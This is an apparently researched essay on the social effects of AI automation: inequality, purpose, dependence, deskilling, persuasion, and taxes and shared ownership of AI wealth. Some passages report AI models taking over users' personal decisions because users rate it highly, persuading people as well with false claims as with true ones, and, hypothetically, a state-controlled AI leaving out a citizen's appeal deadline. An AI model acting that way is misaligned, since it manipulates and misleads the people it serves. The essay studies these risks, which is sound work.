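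Even if people without jobs all had the same income, they would still have less than the owners. There is good evidence that it hurts people to learn that others earn more. In 2001 Norwegian newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29% afterward. When researchers told University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay, those who earned less than others in their department and occupation became less satisfied with their jobs, while those who earned more became no more satisfied.

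Both studies concern colleagues and fellow citizens whose incomes differ by a few times at most. People seem to compare themselves mainly with those around them, so a distant trillionaire might cause less everyday unhappiness than a neighbour with a slightly larger stipend. But owners who bought up the best land, schools and medical care would affect other people's lives even if nobody envied them.

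No study has observed a whole society in which people lived their entire lives without their work being needed, while a small, far richer group owned the machines. Retirees come closest to living without work, but they had careers first, and most can feel that they have earned their rest. A 20-year-old who has never had a job would have to find self-respect in some other way.

### Purpose without need

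In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that many people would be better off without paid work, because modern jobs are often bad for those who do them and are getting worse. He worries more that machines may also take over science, medicine and the other activities through which people improve the world. On his account, a person achieves something only by bringing about a worthwhile result through her own effort and skill. If AI finds every cure, no doctor will have the satisfaction of finding one, even if everyone is healthier.

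Danaher's preferred answer is a life built around games, in a broad sense. He borrows the idea from Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A climber who took a helicopter to the summit, for example, would not have climbed the mountain. Chess supports Danaher's view, because people have kept playing enthusiastically since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, even though no human could now beat a chess program on a phone.

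The findings on hobbies also support him, but those on volunteering and the refugees suggest that his answer is incomplete. Volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated, and the refugees felt more valuable to their families. Much of what people get from work may come from mattering to somebody. A solitary game can't provide that, but a football team that is one player short can, even though nobody needs the match.

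In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes between a world where machines do all the paid jobs and one where human effort isn't needed for anything. In the first, people still have to exercise to stay fit and bring up their own children. In the second, a drug could make them fit without exercise, and a robot could look after a toddler better than her father does. Retirees and lottery winners live, at most, in something like the first world. Their hobbies keep them healthy, and a volunteer who reads to schoolchildren does work the school would otherwise have to pay for. We therefore can't learn much from studies of these people about the second world, which is also much further off. If AI did only cognitive work, people would still have plenty of useful things to do for one another.

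Bostrom worries that people might lack purpose even if they felt good, much as the unemployed Germans gave their lives low marks even after a pleasant day. He is not worried about mood, since a civilisation with that much technology could presumably make everyone cheerful. He thinks people could still find purpose, partly by setting themselves goals that only count if they reach them unaided, and partly through relationships in which someone wants them in particular. For example, a grandfather has a reason to go to the pool for as long as his granddaughter would rather learn to swim from him than from a machine, even if the machine is a better instructor.

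## Dependence and control over one's own life

The grandfather at the pool has a purpose, but he may have no say over whether his next payment arrives. People who live on money from a state or company that doesn't need them have to hope it keeps paying. Even people with secure incomes could lose some control over their lives if they came to rely on AI to tell them what is true and what to do.

### Freedom under a generous ruler

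Philip Pettit counts the ability to control someone as domination, even if that power is never used. His example is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but the law and customs of the 1870s allow him to stop her whenever he likes. Pettit considers her unfree for that reason, and he calls freedom from this kind of power non-domination. Long before Pettit, republicans from ancient Rome to eighteenth-century America thought that being free meant not being "stood over by anyone", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

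The woman with the stipend is in much the same position as Nora. Even if her ruler has paid her on time every month for 20 years, she would be wise not to sign a petition against him or rent a room to one of his critics, so he gets her silence without threatening her. If a company paid her instead, she might have to accept new terms of service every year, and she couldn't vote its directors out.

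Pettit doesn't object to people living on public money, as long as those who pay it have to answer to those who receive it. If courts enforced the woman's right to her stipend, and she could help to vote out a government that cut it, she could be free without working. Pettit has argued for a basic income, provided that people receive it as a right rather than a favour.

Two of his critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the ruler almost certainly won't stop the stipend, the woman is nearly as free as she would be if he couldn't stop it. They can also account for her silence, because someone who would lose her income by criticising the ruler isn't free to both criticise him and keep the income.

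On one view, secure rights and plenty of money could leave people much freer than wage work does. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares many firms to small dictatorships. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants everyone to have the highest unconditional income society can sustain, so that anyone could refuse a bad job or spend ten years learning to paint. Such an income would give much more freedom to a warehouse worker who needs permission to go to the toilet.

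But the warehouse worker can look for another employer, while the woman with the stipend has only one payer. To find another, she would have to move to a different country, which would have little reason to let her in because it would have no use for her work.

A legal right may also protect her less than it seems. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into US Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a communist in the 1930s and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960 by five votes to four, ruling that people who pay into the system don't own their future benefits. Tens of millions of Americans still receive their pensions every month, probably because they vote.

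### What happens to people who depend on others

Chan and colleagues reviewed research on spouses who depend on their partner's income. Women with their own money are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. This suggests that dependence is most harmful when the relationship goes wrong. But some women may find a job because they already plan to leave, which would make the effect of income look larger than it is. Dependence can also be unpleasant while the relationship lasts. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' earnings report more distress than husbands who earn about as much as their wives.

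When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%. Many of these women have jobs when they divorce, but the years they spent raising children have held back their pay. Their standard of living falls this far even though they have legal claims on the couple's property.

State support is safer than a husband's in one way, because it doesn't depend on affection for the recipient. But a government can cut a million people's payments with a single decision. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, Gulf governments reduced subsidies on necessities. When the public objected, they often responded with more repression and tighter limits on civic life. The governments also tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many citizens expected more pay than private firms offered, and some lacked the skills.

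These governments were already authoritarian, and several had become harsher after the Arab uprisings of 2011, so the subsidy cuts probably explain only part of the repression. Rulers also sometimes reversed cuts. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later amid public discontent. The reversal fits Eibl and Hertog's view that rulers look after people they fear.

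### Rising from modest beginnings

Dependence would matter less if people could work their way out of it. Rudolf Laine argued in a 2024 essay that they couldn't once AI had made their labour worthless. At present, talent is hard to buy, because investors often fail to recognise it and gifted people often care about more than pay. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat the much better funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. If AI could supply talent that anyone with enough money could copy, an investor could start hundreds of companies without any founders, and a clever person without money would have nothing to offer him. Laine thinks politics might remain more open than other careers, since voters will probably still want human politicians.

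People from poor families already find it hard to rise. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that an American child whose parents were in the poorest fifth had a 7.5% chance of reaching the richest fifth, compared with 20% if family background made no difference. The chance was 4.4% in Charlotte and 12.9% in San Jose, so where a child grows up matters a great deal. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that about a fifth of the 400 richest Americans had grown up poor.

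Laine is therefore worried about losing upward mobility that only a minority of poor children have. But nearly all of those who do rise do so through a salary or a business they built with their own work, and full automation would remove both. If AI did only cognitive work, an ambitious teenager could still build a plumbing company, but she could no longer become a lawyer or an engineer. Such professions have been among the main ways for bright children from poor families to get ahead.

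People can also become better off without overtaking anyone. Chetty and his colleagues found that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had at the same age, compared with about 50% of those born in the 1980s. They attribute most of the decline to how growth was distributed rather than to slower growth. In a fully automated economy where growth was widely shared, every child could be richer than her parents while families' ranking by wealth never changed. She would live very well but could do almost nothing to change her family's place in that ranking.

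### How people lose the ability to check

A person whose income is completely safe can still lose control of her decisions, and she can do so without making an obvious mistake. Imagine a woman who asks an AI to read her contracts, such as leases and insurance policies, and who used to read them all herself. Whether it is worth her while to check the AI's work depends on

$$\text{value of checking} = e \times s \times L$$

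where *e* is the chance that the AI has missed something, *s* is the chance that she would spot it, and *L* is what the mistake would cost her. Suppose the AI is wrong about one contract in 50 and a mistake costs $2,000. At first she would spot three mistakes in four, so checking is worth $30. It takes an hour, which she values at $20, so she checks.

But she now reads contracts only to check them, and she skims. After a few years she would spot only one mistake in three. Checking is then worth about $13, so she stops and gets no more practice. Supervision became harder to justify for the wholesaler because the AI improved, but in her case the AI is the same and her own skill has declined. She might then hand over her tax return and her medical decisions, because she has come to trust the AI's judgement more than her own.

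Some evidence that doctors lose skills in this way comes from colonoscopies, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a study at four Polish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI. After the clinics introduced it, doctors working without it found one in 22.4% of patients. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats this as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the clinics, such as different patients.

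A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the improvement during AI use was clear. Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed. The trial had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures each in the last phase. Its results are still hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

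These doctors had learned their job before they used AI. The effect on people who are still learning is clearer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to all of them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. That half scored about four points lower out of 27 on a later quiz without AI, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a person most needs to check a machine's work. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided.

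Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two or three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the more curious programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people practised fractions for a few minutes, with or without AI, and then did three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of them and the others 77%. An earlier experiment found a gap of 17 percentage points, but its method for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the difference. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while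 those who asked for hints solved 76%, though both groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so people may have tried less hard than they would at work.

Two other papers report similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a puzzle experiment that people used AI more when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that they were using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to support their practice.

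*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that none of this proves AI is making whole populations less capable. The evidence is also weaker for the end of the process, when people who have practised less delegate more, than for the start. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues both ended with a test taken without AI, so neither could show whether this later delegation happens.

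Checking an AI's work is hard even for people who have kept their skills. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI's wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained to use such systems. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the model later got worse, hospitals and patients would need doctors who still had the skill to notice, even though these scores might lead a manager or a patient to conclude that the doctor was the less reliable of the two.

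### Letting AI decide personal matters

A person can lose some skills without losing much control over her life. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars, but can still go where she wants. She loses control only if she can no longer see her situation accurately, work out what she cares about, or act on it.

For the paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Claude itself sorted the conversations by whether it might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about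 health, but less than 1% of those about software development.

In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and Claude told them the exact words, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say they regretted it because the words weren't their own. The researchers found clear signs that someone had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500 conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

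Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that the researchers considered risky. Companies use ratings to train their models, so a model could learn to take over people's decisions because users like it. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Anthropic studied its own product using its own model, but it had little to gain from these findings.

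### Who owns the adviser

AI advisers can also change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

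The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

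In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. So one conversation with an AI is unlikely to change how someone votes next year. But a person who asks the same AI for advice every day gives it thousands of chances to persuade them. The participants were also paid to sit through conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk that long with a campaign, but many people willingly do so with a chatbot they trust.

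If rival campaigns can use equally good AI, their effects may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, as long as the supplier allows it.

An adviser's owner doesn't need to make it lie. In 2015 White House economists estimated that American savers lost about one percentage point a year on retirement savings invested on the advice of people who earned commission on what they recommended. The industry disputed the figure, but even a loss that small adds up. After 30 years, savings that grow at 5% instead of 6% are worth about a quarter less:

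$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.06}\right)^{30} \approx 0.75$$

Few savers would notice losing one percentage point of return, because they can't see what they would have earned with better advice. An AI adviser that slightly favoured its owner's products would be just as hard to detect. The same AI might also help the saver choose a doctor and decide how to vote.

The two kinds of dependence would be most dangerous together. Suppose the government that pays the woman's stipend also controls the AI she uses. When the government cuts her stipend, she asks the AI whether the cut is fair and what she can do about it. The AI could mention the budget deficit and leave out the deadline for an appeal. If she hasn't read a budget or a benefits rule for herself in ten years, she probably won't notice the omission.

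### What people can do with AI

AI can also free people from depending on one another. Since 2023, blind people have been able to point a phone at a bank statement and have an app called Be My Eyes read and explain it, so they don't have to show it to a neighbour. A wife with no money of her own could ask AI what she would be entitled to in a divorce, instead of paying a lawyer from an account her husband checks. Both gain control over their lives even if they never learn to do these tasks without AI.

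The medical evidence for such gains is stronger than the evidence for lost skills. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced doctors' reading workload by 44%. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

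Whether people learn from an AI can depend on how it is designed. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise maths with ordinary GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. Those who got hints did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as those without AI. A school can choose the version that gives hints, but adults mostly choose for themselves, and a company that earns more when people keep coming back has little reason to steer them towards an AI they might eventually stop needing.

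## Taxes, transfers and shared ownership

Taxes on wages fund most of what governments do. In the United States, individual income tax brings in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so taxes on work provide, at a rough estimate, two-thirds of the total. Corporate tax provides about a tenth. If AI replaced most workers, a government that wanted to pay everyone a stipend would lose much of its revenue just when it needed more.

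Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how much a tax on wages could raise as labour's share of income falls. In their model, the most it can ever raise, as a share of national output, is

$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

where *s* is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the maximum is 46% of output when labour receives 60% of income, but less than 10% when labour receives 10%. American governments now collect about 25% of output in tax. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages alone could raise that much. If the economy had grown enormously, the government might still collect more dollars than it does today. But owners would have far more to spend than the government did, and would bid against it for land and energy.

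### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people do little of the work but still own the machines and buy most of what the machines produce. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption.

Suppose a government adds a 25% tax to every price. People's money then buys 20% less, whether they earned it, inherited it or got it by selling shares. The effect is the same as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on everything people already own. The tax on what people already own still raises revenue when wages have gone.

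A tax on investment income discourages saving in a way that a steady consumption tax doesn't. If a woman invests $1,000 at 5% a year, she has about $4,320 after 30 years. If the state takes 30% of her return each year, she has about $2,810, or 35% less. She would have paid none of this tax if she had spent the $1,000 immediately. A steady consumption tax takes the same fraction whenever she spends, so it gives her no reason to spend now rather than later.

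Even a flat tax on consumption can help poorer people if everyone gets an equal payment from it. Suppose a 25% tax raises $15,000 per person. Someone who buys goods worth $20,000 before tax pays $5,000 and ends up $10,000 better off, while someone who buys goods worth $1 million pays $250,000 and ends up $235,000 worse off. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without work, a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting the rate high enough. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or make more things for themselves. Collecting all present American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%, compared with 27% for the highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union. If the government couldn't raise the rate further, Korinek and Lockwood would accept a tax on investment income as a second-best way to redistribute.

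The bigger problem is that rich people can choose not to spend. An owner who earns $1 billion a year and spends $10 million would pay $2.5 million, or 0.25% of his income, and could reinvest almost all the rest. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy, but point out that nearly all capital could still end up in a few hands. The tax might give everyone a comfortable income while doing little about the political power that comes with great wealth.

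### Harvesting AI capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and use most of what they produce for their own purposes or to build more capital. A few human owners who already had everything they wanted could have much the same effect. Ordinary consumers would then receive too little of the economy's output for a consumption tax to be enough, so the state would have to tax the capital itself. Taxing more capital this year would leave less to grow, as with cutting trees in a forest.

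In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on the capital is

$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

where β is how much people value a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If they value it at 96%, the best tax is 4% of the capital a year, however fast the capital grows. Suppose $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year. A 4% tax gives people $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to keep growing. An 11% tax gives them $13.20 in the first year, but the annual payment grows more slowly, and after 14 years it is smaller than it would have been with the 4% tax.

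The 4% figure depends on a convenient assumption about how much people gain from becoming richer. If extra money matters less to people who are already rich, there is less reason to wait, and Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate for capital growing this fast is about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the government can collect tax from whoever owns all the capital. Kulveit objects that economists take for granted the state's power to enforce property rights, and the same objection applies to its power to tax.

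Economic rent is a good thing to tax in either stage. A chokepoint holder that earns $80 million of rent on each machine would keep making machines even if the government took most of that money. But rent is hard to separate from the reward for taking a risk. If a company spends 20 years on a technology that might never work, investors need the prospect of a large profit, and a government that took all of that profit would discourage the next attempt.

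Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to several taxes proposed specifically for AI. Taxes on robots or computing hardware fall on machines that firms use in production, so in the first stage they would discourage useful investment. They make more sense in the second stage, when the state needs to tax capital directly. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, could work in the first stage if only final consumers paid it. A family using an AI tutor would pay the tax, but a law firm using AI to review contracts would not, since its clients already pay tax on its fees.

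Robot taxes are an exception. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing machines that replace workers can encourage companies to design machines that help workers instead. Such a tax could raise wages while human work still matters, but it stops being effective once machines can do nearly everything better than people.

### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think redistribution should become easier in some ways after full automation, because nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from building more machines. They still prefer it to a progressive tax on consumption, partly because owners could put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.

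They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it would discourage saving less than taxes on the living do. They would also subsidise small inheritances and perhaps give every baby some capital.

An investor can escape a national tax without moving any machines. If she has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all new investment in the other. With a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one in around a decade, and with a 100% return, within a year. Faster obsolescence would speed up the shift, as would robots that could run a factory anywhere. Trammell and Patel add that some capital could move to international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

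Tax havens are small today partly because a country needs workers to have a large economy. If AI removed that limit, a haven could grow larger than the countries trying to punish it. Owners can't move land to a haven, but natural resources earn too small a share of world income for a tax on them alone to prevent extreme inequality.

Governments have had some success in cooperating to tax profits that companies can move between countries. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026, under pressure from the United States, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so this is a discouraging precedent for a global capital tax.

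Albrecht has a different objection, which would apply even if every country took part. Investors can avoid a tax on capital by investing less, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. In his example, new AI hardware must earn 33% a year to leave savers 3% after depreciation. A tax that takes half of the return after depreciation raises the required 33% to 36%. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital receives 70% of income, investors would eventually cut back until wages had fallen by about 18%. Workers would lose wages worth 5.5% of the original national output and the tax would raise only 4.8%, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

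The result assumes that savers won't accept less than 3% after tax. Albrecht accepts that this may be wrong, and if very rich owners would keep saving for almost any return, workers would lose much less. His objection is strongest during the transition, when workers still have wages to lose, but Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes then anyway. It would matter much less after full automation if wages were already a tiny part of people's income.

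### What a fifth of national output would buy

US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, or roughly $90,000 per person. A fifth of it would pay everyone $18,000 a year, slightly more than the official poverty line for someone living alone. If the economy became five times as large while prices and the population stayed the same, a fifth of it would pay everyone $90,000 a year, as much as today's GDP per person.

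Funding the payment would raise total tax from 25% to about 45% of output, roughly what Denmark collects now. It could cost less if it replaced some pensions and benefits. But $90,000 might be worth much less than it sounds in a city where rich owners had bid up housing prices, even if machine-made goods were very cheap.

### Who controls the payment

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing AI income by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that can pay dividends to citizens or help finance public services. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives people shares or other income-earning assets in their own names. Universal basic services would provide free housing, food and other necessities, going further than the welfare states of Norway and Sweden. The table adds these services to Trammell and Ho's scale,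 next to a basic income.

| Method | Who can stop the payment | If an AI company moves abroad | What people could lose by handling money badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | They can keep giving, but nobody can make them | Gifts they have already received |
| Universal basic income | The government | The government may lose the tax that pays for it | Past payments, but the next one still comes |
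| Universal basic services | The government | The same risk as for a basic income | Nothing, because they receive no cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government, and in part the companies' directors | The fund keeps its shares and dividends | Past dividends, though bad managers could lose everyone's money |
| Universal basic capital | Company directors, or a government that seizes the shares | People keep their shares and dividends | All their capital, unless the law stops them from selling it or borrowing against it |
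| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | The same people, but owners can retaliate | A remote switch might still work | Their machines, and possibly other people's if they misuse the switch |

Philanthropy offers the least security, but a company can turn a vague promise into a contract. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, proposed a windfall clause. An AI company that signed one would promise to share a large part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output, which is over $1 trillion a year. No company earns that much now, so signing would cost little at first.

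Companies can change such promises before they pay out anything. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% in the company. The nonprofit may end up with more or less money than under the cap, but the public had no vote on the change.

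With a basic income, the woman who lives on a stipend still depends on her government, though she can spend the money as she likes. Free services give her less choice but protect her better against rising prices. If rents double, a fixed payment covers half as much housing, but she would still pay nothing for a free flat. But she would have to live where the government put her, and a ruler could use housing to reward loyalty.

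Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to provide capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares. Many people might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could protect everyone, including people who wouldn't buy shares themselves, from domination by a few owners. And a large public fund could invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and use their votes together.

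A grant of capital can easily fail. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, but many sold them for very little or gave them to investment funds that later disappeared. In a country without jobs, people who lost their capital could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel suggest governments might have to limit how fast people can spend it.

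Owning shares also doesn't guarantee much influence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller share of its stock, because his shares carry extra votes. A UBC scheme that gave people non-voting shares would provide income but little political agency. Even with voting shares, millions of small owners would need to organise before directors had to listen to them.

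Kill switches would let citizens shut down or even destroy machines they owned. Trammell and Ho offer the idea as an extreme example and warn that building such switches carelessly into important equipment would carry immense risks. The idea appeals because people could switch off machines much as workers now withdraw their labour. A factory with spare machines could ignore one owner, so people would still have to act together. A switch that let one person cut a hospital's power would give that person too much leverage. Hackers, or a government planning to seize power, could also try to disable the switches first.

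Each step towards ownership makes payments harder for the government to stop, but creates new ways to lose the money. Poor people might therefore be safest with a mixture, such as free essential services, a basic income and shares they couldn't sell. Korinek and Lockwood also see public ownership as insurance against uncertainty. The shares would pay little if AI fell short of expectations, but people would then still have wages. If AI replaced workers, the shares would probably pay much more.

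### What Alaska and Norway have learned

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil-funded Permanent Fund since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, and in most years it has been between $1,000 and $2,000. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but not the dividend.

In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's dividend from about $2,000 to $1,022 to free money for other uses. A legislator and two former legislators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The legislature has argued over the dividend almost every year since. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so larger dividends leave less money for schools.

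Alaskans have received payments from the state's oil fund for more than 40 years. Someone who expects rulers to stop paying whenever they can might not have predicted this. But Alaskans can vote, and politicians fear them. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

Norway's fund is about 20 times larger and makes no direct payments to citizens. It invests abroad, and the government has committed to spending only about 3% of its value in an average year, mainly on public services. Norwegians therefore have to trust their government to spend the money well, but nobody can sell their share of the fund when they are short of money. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so the failure of one AI company would hardly affect it, although it still lost 14% in 2022.

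Owning shares has also caused Norway political trouble. In 2025, politicians argued over its fund's investments in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza. That November, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules pending a government review, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell shares in big technology companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Even a very large shareholder may struggle to influence the companies on which its income depends.

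### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal on 18 June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could also use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt the public.

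To divide a fifth of current GDP among everyone at the same payout rate, a fund would need about $123 trillion, more than 17 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still making losses, so the fund might have to sell some of its shares every year to pay the dividend. Sanders' office says that the companies would bear any losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, everyone's dividend would halve too.

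Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, and that companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest. They would also give the government half of any new shares they issued, including those used to pay employees. The supposedly one-time tax would therefore keep affecting companies that sold new shares to build data centres. Korinek and Lockwood find that a genuine one-time tax on existing capital distorts investment less than a continuing tax, but only if investors believe the government won't repeat it.

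Collecting the tax in shares may be less of a legal problem than it sounds. The LPE Project, which supports such a tax, points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells.

Senators from both parties had other doubts, which Chalfant (2026) collected in *Debatable*. Mike Rounds, a Republican, didn't want the government to own part of one company and then watch a better one overtake it. Angus King, an independent, said the government would have a conflict of interest when considering rules that could reduce its own profits. Voters who lived on AI dividends might share that conflict, much as Alaskans have reason to want more oil production.

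A fund that owned a little of every company would avoid Rounds' problem but have less control over each one. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report, notes that Norway limits its fund to 10% of any listed company. A 50% stake would give the public far more influence, provided the commissioners worked in the public's interest. If a president could choose obedient commissioners, the same shares would help unite the governing elite with the owners of AI. According to the report, the bill had virtually no chance of passing Congress.

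Donald Trump was also interested in public stakes, but his advisers disagreed about how to hold them. According to TAG24, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into "Trump accounts" for children. These accounts already exist and are a small form of UBC. Under a 2025 law, the government gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000, invested in funds that track American shares. At 5% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday.

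In April OpenAI published a paper suggesting new taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduced the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) reported that many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives. The paper drew more than 400 responses, and in August OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 independent projects. The grants pay for research but do not commit OpenAI to any tax or transfer of shares.

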